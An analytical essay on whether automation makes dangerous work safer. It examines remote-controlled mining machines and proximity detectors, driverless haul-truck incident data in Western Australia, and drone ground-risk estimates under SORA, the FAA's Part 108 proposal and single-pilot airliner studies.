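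Later studies have usually found smaller offsets. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) examined American seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR racing and found that drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit. It is reasonable to expect some offset from a safety measure, but expecting a complete offset requires specific evidence.

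The figures on roof falls also suggest a partial offset, since mines with deeper cuts had about the same accident rate as other mines. Peltzman's driver chooses to go faster, gets there sooner and bears much of the risk. But in a mine, the company chooses the depth of the cut and sells the extra coal, while the risk falls on the operator and the roof-bolting crew, who might not have accepted that exchange.

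### The 2015 rule on proximity detection

By 2015 MSHA had decided that training alone would not end the crushing deaths. Its *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015) requires equipment that stops the machine before it touches anyone. Generators on the machine produce a magnetic field, and each miner in the area wears a device that measures the field, which is stronger closer to the machine. As a miner approaches, the system first gives a warning with lights and sound, then disables the tracks and the boom. About half of the 863 machines in use already had such a system, and mines had until March 2018 to fit the rest.

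MSHA first proposed a rule that would stop the machine whenever an operator came too close, even during cutting. Commenters objected that this would push operators away from the machine and into the path of the shuttle cars that haul the coal. An internal MSHA study from 2002 had reached a similar conclusion. The final rule therefore applies only when the machine is moving between faces or repositioning. This gave up little protection, because all 34 deaths from 1984 to 2013 that MSHA thought detection could have prevented had happened at those times.

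MSHA expected the rule to prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. It estimated annual benefits of $6.0 million and annual costs of $4.7 million. Bissert, Carr and DuCarme (2016) at NIOSH reviewed reports on 39 deaths around continuous miners from 1984 to 2015 and judged that ordinary detection systems could have prevented 82% of them. The exceptions included accidents during maintenance, when the system would get in the way and crews would be unlikely to use it.

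People have continued to die, including some who had working detectors. Thirteen days after MSHA published the rule, and before it took effect, a remote-controlled machine pinned and killed its operator (MSHA, *Fatality Alert*, 2015). In June 2017, another machine crushed a 32-year-old operator working alone in West Virginia. Claims Journal (2017) reports that state investigators found he had switched on an override that stopped the system from detecting him. The override was meant for emergencies, but operators at the mine used it when repositioning machines.

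A death in Illinois on 5 March 2026 followed a similar pattern. According to MSHA's *Machinery Accident Fatality Report* (2026), the operator had put his wearable device inside a metal part of the conveyor boom. The metal shielded it from the magnetic field, so he could stand anywhere around the machine while it moved. Another operator told investigators that this was common practice. A foreman had caught the victim doing it a week earlier and spoken to him, but the mine took no further action. When investigators placed the device where the operator had been standing and drove the machine towards it, the system stopped the machine every time.

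The system also hindered the rescue. The machine would not move while the rescuers' own devices were inside the shutdown zone, so two of them had to take theirs off and throw them clear. The man who then moved the machine off the victim was not wearing his device, because he had left it inside the boom of another machine.

These cases show how a safeguard can fail, but they are not evidence that the rule has failed, because there is no fatality report when the system stops a machine in time. MSHA expected the rule to prevent about one death a year. A fair test would compare deaths per machine-hour before and after 2018. Still, the 82% estimate assumes that the system can detect the miner, and operators have a daily reason to defeat a device that keeps stopping their work.

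Better design could weaken that reason. Bissert and colleagues describe a NIOSH prototype that locates the miner and blocks only the machine movements that could hit them. They assessed two versions on paper against the same 39 deaths. One could have prevented 82%, as many as an ordinary system, but the other only 62%, because it let the machine drive forwards or backwards with a person beside it.

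### Did remote control save lives overall?

No study appears to have measured whether operators of cutting machines were safer on board or on the ground. Colley and colleagues counted the people crushed by remote-controlled machines, but not the operators whom remote control had saved. Bauer and Bise compared deep cuts with shallow ones, rather than the two operator positions.

Crushing killed an average of 2.4 people a year in 2000–2004, so as a rough estimate, remote control had to prevent at least that many other deaths a year to avoid increasing the total. By Bauer and colleagues' figures, roof falls killed about 23 operators and helpers on cutting and loading machines from 1988 to 1992, or 4.6 a year, even though many operators had already stopped riding on the machines. Remote control could plausibly have prevented another two or three deaths a year, but nobody has shown that it did.

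To find out, researchers would need the number of onboard and remote-controlled machines in each year and the hours they ran. They would also need the depth of the cuts, and deaths and injuries from every cause among operators, helpers and mechanics. MSHA's accident form had no question about whether a machine was remote-controlled, so Colley and colleagues had to search the written descriptions for clues. Mines converted at different times, so researchers could compare those that had just converted with those that had not yet converted. This would help separate the effect of remote control from that of other changes, such as better roof supports.

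Dust may well matter more than either kind of accident. Black lung, which coal dust causes, has killed far more American miners than continuous mining machines have, so even a modest reduction in the dust that operators breathed could outweigh all the crushing deaths. Because the disease takes years to develop and accident reports do not record it, researchers would have to estimate the benefit by comparing dust measurements at the onboard seat with those where remote operators stand.

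## Did driverless haul trucks make mines safer for everyone on site?

Coal miners still stood beside the machines they operated by remote control, but nobody has to stand beside a driverless haul truck while it works. Most of the people it could still hit are therefore in other vehicles.

Haul truck drivers faced serious risk. On a night shift in August 2018, a driver in Western Australia was taking a full load of ore down a long ramp when he lost control, crashed into an earth bank and died, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. Three months earlier, according to the regulator's summary quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, a driverless truck in the same state had slid on a wet ramp, spun about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side, with no driver inside to be hurt.

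### How a driverless fleet works

Staff in a control room lay out virtual lanes on a digital map of the mine and assign each truck a place to load and a place to tip. The software then reserves one stretch of road at a time ahead of each truck and keeps other driverless trucks out of it. Screens show the reserved stretch as a "permission line" in front of the truck.

Driverless haul trucks detect obstacles with laser and radar sensors. In the 2010s, these systems could not tell one kind of object from another, so a truck might brake as hard for a tumbleweed as for a car. The trucks also depend on a wireless network and stop as soon as they lose the connection.

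Ordinary vehicles in the same area broadcast their positions, and the software surrounds each one with a "safety bubble" that the trucks must not enter. A screen in the vehicle shows its driver where the trucks are and which way they will go. Vehicles without this equipment have to follow an escort that has it. A driver who needs to work in one spot can press a button to lock that area on the map and keep the trucks out, but has to remember to do so.

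Many people may work under these arrangements. The mining company BHP has 41 driverless trucks at its South Flank mine alongside about 185 other machines, according to the trade journal AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to 'eliminate' fatalities*. The excavators that fill the trucks still need an operator on board because no manufacturer has automated loading, according to Australia's Mining Monthly.

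### What one mine recorded

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines the incident database of one Western Australian mine for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from crewed to driverless trucks. It reports 998 incidents involving a haul truck. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar, where the driverless truck hit the water cart in 2014.

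| | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Slides and lane departures | 20 | 190 |
| Encounters with clean-up machines, road-maintenance machines and light vehicles | 23 | 93 |
| Most common hazard | Driver awareness (140) | Road conditions (116) |

The driverless trucks' incident rate was only about a tenth lower than the crewed trucks' rate. But an "incident" can be anything from a back injury to a truck drifting out of its virtual lane on an empty road. Crewed trucks don't have virtual lanes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

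The injury data are more informative. Judging from the counts and rates, crewed trucks ran for about 585,000 hours and driverless trucks for about 499,000, and the injury rate fell from about 233 per million hours to 6. Much of the crewed total was sore backs, shoulders and necks from rough roads and heavy loading, which driverless trucks eliminate because nobody sits in them.

This injury count seems to leave out everyone else, though. Pascoe and colleagues describe the three injuries counted for driverless trucks: one person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, one was hurt when a truck braked suddenly during a test, and one put a hand into a spinning laser sensor. The water-cart driver, injured at the same mine during the study period, is not among them. That collision presumably appears under another heading, such as truck damage.

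For workers in smaller vehicles, recorded encounters rose nearly fivefold per hour driven. Most of the increase involved dozers and other machines that clean up around the excavator, whose incidents rose from 3 to 66. The software can switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, so a dozer operator who isn't watching the screen may suddenly have a truck coming into the work area. Some of the increase may only reflect better records, since a truck's braking for a dozer is recorded electronically, while two drivers may not report a near miss. But incidents with other haulage-class vehicles on the road fell from 78 to 29, and haul trucks' failures to give way to each other fell from 74 to none.

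### A tenth lower or nine-tenths lower?

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a much larger improvement, a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate. Across the whole site, with both kinds of truck together, the rate fell from 589 incidents per million hours in 2014, the first year, to 51 in 2018, the last. The figures of 968 and 866 instead compare the two kinds of truck over the whole period. Both comparisons could be right if the driverless trucks started badly and then improved.

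The yearly rates, which were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, make the 90% fall less convincing. By 2017 the rate was only 8% below where it had started, so almost the entire fall came the following year. Pascoe and colleagues attribute the fall to fewer incidents and more hours driven. A tenfold improvement in one year is possible, but a change in what staff reported, or in how the mine counted hours, could produce the same drop.

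The figures are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the site over the whole period, which fits 998 incidents in a little over a million hours. But the highest yearly rate was 858, and an average cannot be higher than every year that goes into it. The yearly rates and the averages must therefore use different counts of incidents or hours. Without the hours for each year, readers cannot tell which set is right or put much confidence in either the 10% or the 90%. The drop in injuries to drivers and technicians is more reliable, because the hours would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 40 to account for it.

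Pascoe and colleagues also found that staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents under "financial" impact instead of "safety", presumably because a truck with nobody aboard can hit something and cost the mine money without hurting anyone. They found these incidents only after widening their search. A mine that counted only "safety" incidents would understate the incident rate of its driverless trucks.

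### Fifty-three reports to the regulator

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed the more serious cases, using 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. The summaries don't include hours driven, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate, but they do show how these systems go wrong.

In ten cases a driverless truck lost traction on a wet road. Crewed trucks slide too, but a driver can see the rain, slow down and warn the others. A driverless fleet relies on traction control and on somebody entering a lower speed limit for the wet stretch. Two of the ten trucks slid into another driverless truck, which put nobody in danger. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is unknown whether driverless trucks lose traction more often, though they think an alert, experienced driver would probably have noticed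 the conditions and adapted.

The largest group was 18 cases in which an ordinary vehicle entered the stretch of road reserved for a truck. Seven ended in a collision. Often the driver entered despite having a screen that showed the truck. In March 2016 a water-cart driver saw a truck approaching on the screen, judged that there was room, drove on and collided with it. In June 2019 a light tower blocked another water-cart driver's view, and the driver misread a truck's position on the screen and stopped three metres from it. In a third case, the driver of a light vehicle was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats instead of at the junction ahead, and the vehicles stopped about four metres apart.

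The screen gives drivers information they would otherwise lack, but reading it takes their eyes off the road. When both vehicles have drivers, each can correct for the other's mistakes. A driver who makes a mistake near a driverless truck has to rely on the truck's sensors and brakes to correct for it.

### What was missing in 2014 and 2019

The water-cart collision and the near miss involving two workers boarding stopped trucks both occurred despite several safeguards. The table shows what happened to each safeguard, based on WorkSafe Western Australia's reports.

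| Safeguard | Water-cart collision, August 2014 | Boarding near miss, December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Staff opened a turning loop in the software without marking the junction or telling drivers | Staff were unclear about what the trucks would do in each mode |
| Warning to the worker | The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path | Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the operators did not notice them |
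| Separation | The two routes crossed | Safety bubbles around nearby vehicles held the trucks until staff switched those vehicles off |
| The truck's sensors | Detected the cart too late to stop | Did not detect a person about to board |

In 2014 the mine most clearly lacked a check that staff had marked a new road on the ground before opening it in the software. The screen and the brakes were later chances to recover from that omission, but the truck was travelling at 40 km/h, or 11 metres per second, which left little time. According to Pascoe and colleagues, the industry in Western Australia later introduced software that predicts where ordinary vehicles are heading, so trucks can slow earlier.

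In the 2019 incident, there was no reliable way to immobilise the trucks. They were in "exception mode", in which a truck waits for an obstruction to clear and then carries on. Workers can safely approach a truck only when it is "suspended", and from the ground only the indicator lights showed the difference. A lock that only the person boarding could release would have kept the truck still regardless of what anyone in the control room believed. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) also lists limited network backup, and suggests that earlier communication faults may have made staff less alert to the danger.

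The regulator asked mines to define when a truck is in a safe state to approach and to make that state recognisable in the field. It also told them to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. If that works, it is safer, because nobody has to climb onto the truck to recover it.

Apart from the trailer that took down the network, the equipment in 2019 worked as designed. The equipment also worked as designed in October 2018, when a worker restarted a stopped driverless truck by hand and drove it up a ramp into the path of another. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab showed this. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that analysing what happens when each part fails is not enough for these systems. They recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also covers harmful interactions between working parts.

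### Drivers who expect the truck to stop

In January 2018 a driverless truck was turning right at a junction when an oncoming light vehicle failed to give way. The truck braked to a stop, and the light vehicle passed less than ten metres away. Its driver never reported the incident, which came to light from the truck's recordings. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone could overlook a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop and deliberately drove through. They add that the same manoeuvre could plausibly kill someone on a wet road.

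This would be offsetting behaviour of the kind Peltzman described, and it could increase collisions even if driverless trucks stop more reliably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers cut in front of crewed trucks 10 times a year and the trucks fail to stop once in 100 times. That gives 0.1 collisions a year. If driverless trucks fail only once in 1,000 times, but drivers now cut in 200 times a year, collisions double to 0.2 a year.

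No one knows whether anything like this happens. The January 2018 case is one incident, and the motive suggested for the driver is a reasonable guess. The trucks record what passes in front of them, so a mine could compare how often drivers cut in during the first and third years of driverless operation. An increase would give the mine a warning well before anyone was hurt.

### The companies' figures

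BHP and its competitor Rio Tinto both report large safety gains. AMSJ quotes BHP's chief technical officer, Laura Tyler, as saying that potentially fatal vehicle near misses fell by 90% at Jimblebar and Newman after automation. In figures that Haight and Burgess-Limerick collected, BHP credits driverless trucks with 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without them. Rio Tinto counted 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its crewed ones.

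All of these point the same way, and it's reasonable to expect some gain because reserved roads prevent many conflicts between trucks. It's much less clear how large the gain is, or how much of it reaches people in other vehicles. Each company chose what to count and what to compare it with. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. The rates also depend heavily on which events are counted. Rio Tinto's figure for crewed sites is 2.76 near-collisions per million hours, while Jimblebar's crewed trucks had 968 incidents of all kinds, about 350 times as many.

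Outsiders have no common public database for checking such claims. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data internationally but found detailed descriptions only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 American mining incidents from 2010 to 2020, and none involved automated mining equipment. The cases that first looked relevant involved equipment such as automatic doors and conveyors.

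In Canada, the Government of British Columbia (2023) requires mines to report uncommanded movements of autonomous equipment and publishes short weekly summaries. One from May 2023 describes five haul trucks driving over a fallen rock that their sensors had missed, and another from 2024 describes a driverless truck leaving its planned route while a light vehicle was in the area. The summaries don't include hours driven, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them.

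Workers have asked who is still at risk from driverless trucks. At Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, one driverless truck overturned and another hit a shovel about a week later. No injuries were reported. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, a news report, quotes the union's leader, Patricio Tapia, saying that workers no longer drive the trucks but still do jobs around them, such as maintaining the roads. BHP, which runs the mine, replied that it had trained more than 4,800 workers in its automation process.

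### Rules, fleets and deaths

Western Australia has had a code of practice for autonomous mining since 2015. The supplier has to tell the mine about the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains after all the safeguards, and the mine has to understand that risk, train its staff and investigate incidents. In New South Wales, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) names five critical controls that its inspectors will assess:

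- the layout and construction of roads
- separation of people from vehicles
- proximity detection and collision avoidance
- autonomous systems that are fit for purpose
- effective isolation, so that a machine cannot move while someone works on it

The first two cover what went wrong in 2014, and the last covers the boarding incident. However, separation may become harder. Early driverless mines mostly kept crewed haul trucks away from driverless ones, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that newer installations often mix the two. At mixed sites, drivers of crewed haul trucks also depend on the system.

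Driverless fleets are growing quickly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. The number is probably well above that now. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, had more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines by July 2026, mostly in China. As with the inspection drones, total risk could rise even if the risk per hour falls, because the vehicles run for more hours.

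As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a death in an accident with a driverless haul truck. The death at Peak Downs in July 2026 does not count, because Resources Safety & Health Queensland mentions the truck's driver. The lack of reported deaths is encouraging, but a death in a country that publishes little about mining accidents could easily go unnoticed abroad.

Even a record of no deaths would be limited evidence that driverless trucks made mines safer for everyone, because deaths involving haul trucks were already rare. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul-truck accidents in Western Australia from 2000 to 2012, when nearly all the trucks had drivers. That is about one every two and a half years statewide, and some of those killed may have been the trucks' own drivers. Part of the state's fleet could therefore run without drivers for years and kill nobody, even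 if it was no safer for the people around it.

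## Who is at risk when an aircraft has no pilot on board?

Unlike a stalled haul truck, an aircraft that fails in flight has to come down somewhere. With no pilot on board, people on the ground and people in other aircraft are the two main groups still at risk. Crewed aircraft also crash into houses and collide with other aircraft, so the count should include only the difference in risk between crewed and uncrewed flight.

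### The ground-risk formula

The risk to people on the ground is a product of four numbers:

expected deaths per flight hour = rate of uncontrolled crashes × people per square metre × area struck × chance that a person struck dies

Suppose a small drone crashes out of control once in 10,000 flight hours over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. The crash hits an area of 10 square metres, and half of the people struck die. All four inputs are illustrative.

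0.0001 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

That is one death in two million flight hours, or 0.5 per million.

The crash rate is the least certain input. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) reviews earlier models and finds that most took the rate from expert opinion, with values from 0.00001 to 0.0001 per hour. One team used real failure data but did not disclose them. The tenfold range in crash rates produces a tenfold range in the estimated risk.

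The area a crashing drone would strike is also uncertain. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) uses a circle as wide as the aircraft is long, which is 7 square metres for a 3-metre drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives 65 square metres for the same size. EASA's figure is larger because the standard model, explained in its *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), assumes a fixed-wing drone that glides down at 35 degrees and then slides. As it glides, it can hit a person 1.8 metres tall anywhere along the last 2.6 metres of its path. A helicopter-style drone that drops steeply covers less ground, so EASA allows a smaller figure for it.

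The chance of death depends on how hard the drone hits and on what is in the way. Trees and roofs absorb some of the energy, and most people are indoors most of the time, so a formula that treats everyone as standing in the open will overstate the risk from a light drone.

### When does the ground risk cancel the gain?

For years, American general aviation has had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). General aviation covers most civil flying outside the airlines, including crop spraying and power-line patrols, so this rate is only a rough guide to the risk in either job. If each fatal accident kills one pilot, the pilot's risk is 10 deaths per million flight hours, 20 times the risk from the drone in the example.

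The drone would cancel that gain over a place 20 times as crowded, with 20,000 people per square kilometre, about the density of Paris. Such places have few power lines and no crops. But the result depends heavily on the drone's size. The table below uses EASA's areas and leaves the crash rate and the chance of death unchanged.

| Drone size, up to | Area struck | Deaths per million hours over the suburb | Density that cancels the gain |
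|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6.5 m² | 0.3 | 31,000 people per km² |
| 3 m | 65 m² | 3 | 3,100 people per km² |
| 8 m | 650 m² | 33 | 310 people per km² |

An 8-metre drone with this crash rate would therefore be more dangerous than the crewed aircraft over any ordinary suburb, but still much safer over farmland. More flying also lowers the population density at which deaths on the ground cancel the gain. If the first drone flew five hours in place of each crewed hour, that density would fall from 20,000 to 4,000. The comparison leaves out the people on the ground killed by the crewed aircraft, which makes the drone look slightly more dangerous than it is.

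### How often do uncrewed aircraft crash?

The best-known long record of drone accidents is military. For *When Drones Fall from the Sky* (2014), Craig Whitlock of the *Washington Post* obtained the US Air Force's figures for its most serious class of accident, which covers deaths and very expensive damage but not losses to enemy fire.

| Aircraft | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
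| Predator drone, first dozen years | 13.7 |
| Predator drone, from 2009 | 4.8 |
| Reaper drone, from 2009 | 3.2 |
| F-16 fighter, same recent years | 2.0 |
| F-15 fighter, same recent years | 1.5 |

Whitlock counted more than 400 crashes of large American military drones since 2001, none of which had killed anyone. This was due in good part to where they flew. A Predator's wingspan of roughly 15 metres puts it in EASA's class for aircraft up to 20 metres, for which a crash is assumed to strike 6,500 square metres. At the Predator's later accident rate, the formula gives about 160 deaths per million hours over the suburb, 16 times the civil pilot's risk. This estimate is too high, because many of the accidents happened on or near runways, and EASA warns that its standard areas can be too large for light, slow aircraft. Even if the area were a tenth as large, the ground risk would exceed the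 pilot's.

People often say that designers accept less reliability when nobody is on board, and the early Predator fits that description. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study found that engine and flight-control failures caused over 60% of American military drone losses and human error only about 17%, whereas human error is the main cause of crewed aircraft losses. But the Predator's crash rate later fell, which suggests that some of the gap reflected immaturity. The Predator went to war as barely more than a prototype, and new crewed fighters also crashed often in their first years. By 2014 the Reaper was still crashing more often than the fighters, but about twice as often, not ten times.

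Accepting less reliability can also be the right decision when a drone flies over empty desert, where spending heavily to prevent crashes would save drones but almost no lives. The same design becomes dangerous if the operator later flies it over a town.

Civil drones have far less public data. Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and shopping, has reported more than 100 million miles of flight without a serious injury. At about 60 miles per hour, that is some 1.7 million hours. Having no deaths in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 deaths per million hours. Zipline would need about 3 million hours without a death for us to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one per million. Much of its flying has also been over the countryside in Africa, so its record would not apply directly to an American suburb.

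Other operators' accidents are reported without the number of hours flown, so they don't give an accident rate. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other, killing nobody. The collisions suggest that a second drone will repeat the first one's mistake when a second pilot might have seen the wreckage and avoided the crane.

### How SORA sorts flights by risk

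Regulators can't wait for millions of hours of data before approving a flight, so many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5 has applied across the European Union since 29 September 2025, according to EU Drone Port, although member states may accept applications under the old version for a while.

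JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Its target for collisions with crewed aircraft is less than one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly avoid other aircraft by sight, and less than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. The gap between the two collision targets makes sense because they can imply similar death rates. If each collision killed two people in a light aircraft, one collision per 10 million hours would mean 0.2 deaths per million hours. If each killed 150 people in an airliner, one per billion hours would mean 0.15 deaths per million hours.

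JARUS chose these targets so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does. The ground target is a tenth of the civil pilot's risk, so SORA would stop many flights that would reduce total expected deaths.

The operator first looks up a ground risk class, using the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. Part of the table is shown here.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m | Up to 3 m | Up to 8 m |
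|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Outside the first row, the table expresses the ground-risk formula. Moving down one row means ten times as many people, and moving right one column means ten times the area struck. Either step adds one to the class, so a drone one class higher has to crash a tenth as often to meet the same target.

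A 3-metre drone that inspects power lines over small farms, with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, has a ground risk class of 4. If the line crosses a suburb, the class rises to 6 because the operator has to use the suburb's density, either for the whole flight or for that stretch assessed separately. Safeguards can reduce the class. A well-tested parachute, for example, can lower it by one or two points, and a drone too light to break through a roof can also get a reduction because people indoors are sheltered. An operation with a class above 7 falls outside SORA, and the operator would probably need to certify the drone much as a manufacturer certifies a crewed aircraft.

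The air risk class, from a to d, rates how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft. It depends on altitude, distance from airports, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, and whether the land below is urban. In class a, which includes reserved airspace, encounters are so rare that the drone needs no equipment to avoid them. Classes b, c and d require increasingly capable systems for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, unless someone is watching the drone directly. In class b below 500 feet, JARUS expects drones to avoid other aircraft mostly by descending rapidly, which protects people in the other aircraft but sends the drone towards people on the ground.

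Together, the ground and air classes give an assurance level from I to VI. The farm flight, at ground class 4 and air class b, is at level III. Crossing the suburb raises it to level V. The operator has to meet up to 17 safety objectives, covering design, maintenance, training, weather and human error, with stronger evidence at each higher level. SORA also requires containment, to keep a drone that leaves its planned area from reaching a nearby crowd. The operator has to consider the surrounding land as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km.

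The table that combines the two classes uses the worse of the two. A drone that is risky for people both on the ground and in the air gets the same level as one that is equally risky for only one of those groups. Separate targets partly justify this, since each group gets the protection it needs. But nobody adds the two risks together, as a full count would.

### People outside the SORA count

SORA protects people who are not involved in the operation. It leaves out participants, such as the mechanic who works near the propellers or the crew who launch the drone, on the grounds that they should give informed consent to the risk. As in the mines, the workers nearest to the machine need a separate assessment, and a company that treats SORA as its whole safety case could forget to make one. Remote pilots also face a different kind of harm, psychological strain.

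The current version also excludes collisions between two drones, even when one carries passengers. Damage to critical infrastructure needs its own assessment, because JARUS considers it too hard to measure in a way that suits every country. The calculation could therefore omit serious harm, such as a drone cutting off a hospital's electricity. It also leaves out non-fatal injuries and slow harms such as toxic emissions. For drones that fly together, JARUS recommends checking for shared failures, such as the loss of a satellite navigation signal.

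More basically, SORA doesn't compare a drone with the helicopter it would replace. It compares the drone only with a fixed target, so an operator gets no credit for taking two people out of a dangerous cockpit and no penalty for adding flights that replace nothing. The target is also a rate per hour, so it doesn't limit total deaths. If operators in a country flew 10 million hours a year and all just met the target, ten people on the ground could be expected to die each year, even though every flight had been approved.

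It might be fair for a SORA assessment to leave out the crew who are no longer at risk, because someone on the ground gains nothing from a pilot's safety and didn't agree to take on risk for it. But an analyst who wants to know whether a change saves lives has to count the crew as well.

### Who gives way in American airspace

In the United States, most commercial drones still have to stay within sight of their pilot or an observer. Flying further requires an individual waiver (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). In November 2026, for example, the FAA let Skyways fly a drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). This route is close to an ideal case for the ground-risk formula because there is hardly anyone to hit between the shore and the platform.

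Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace most of this case-by-case approval. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, it would cover routine flights at or below 400 feet from sites with controlled access, but would not allow drones to carry people. AirData, which sells drone software, gives the weight limit as 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), up from 55 pounds (25 kg) under the present rules. If a 600 kg drone fell on a house, the damage would be closer to a light aircraft's than to a small drone's.

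The most disputed part of the proposal affects people in other aircraft. Under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would reverse the long-standing principle that drones give way to crewed aircraft. DroneXL (2026) blames the dispute for the FAA missing a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026.

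The case for the change is that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, and the equipment to do this is fairly cheap. But a crop-duster pilot without it would be responsible for avoiding a small drone that is hard to see, while flying low and watching for wires. The rule would move some of the work of preventing a collision from a company with nobody on board to a pilot who could die in it, even though the drone itself would be no more dangerous. Collisions could still become rarer overall if most pilots responded by fitting the equipment.

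The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, and it was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The text under review is not public, so it is unclear whether it still includes the right-of-way change. The FAA had reopened public comments on that change in January, and a later report from Congress's audit office found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

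### When the second pilot is the safeguard

On airliners, by contrast, the people most exposed are the passengers, and the pilots are there partly to protect them. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Airlines could then cover some long routes with two pilots instead of three or four.

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study flights with only one pilot at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots at the controls "can currently not be demonstrated". They based this on published research, interviews, a survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

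One difficulty with having a lone pilot is detecting when that pilot is ill. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can see sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are less accurate than a colleague, especially when the pilot is impaired but still conscious. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in the cruise may have no reason to make any inputs for a long time.

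The sleeping pilot also cannot take over immediately, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found that hard to follow. Several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, which is understandable if an engine is on fire and the woken pilot is the captain.

A pilot flying alone can also make ordinary mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error lasted until the second pilot came back and they went through the options together. A more mundane obstacle is that the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks.

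This evidence does not show that the arrangement would cause crashes. The simulator tests were small and found no measurable effect of grogginess on performance. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, although the resting pilot was already awake when it started. The manufacturers gave few details of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well they work. For an airliner, this lack of proof is enough reason to wait. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA has paused its work on the rules until cockpit technology improves.

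Little safety gain offsets this doubt, because the sleeping pilot is still on the aircraft and would die in the same crash. Removing a pilot from the aircraft would barely help. With 302 people on board, taking one off reduces the deaths in a total loss by a third of one percent, so an equally small rise in the crash rate would cancel the benefit. If a cargo drone replaced an aircraft with a lone pilot, the crash rate could rise much more before the benefit was lost.

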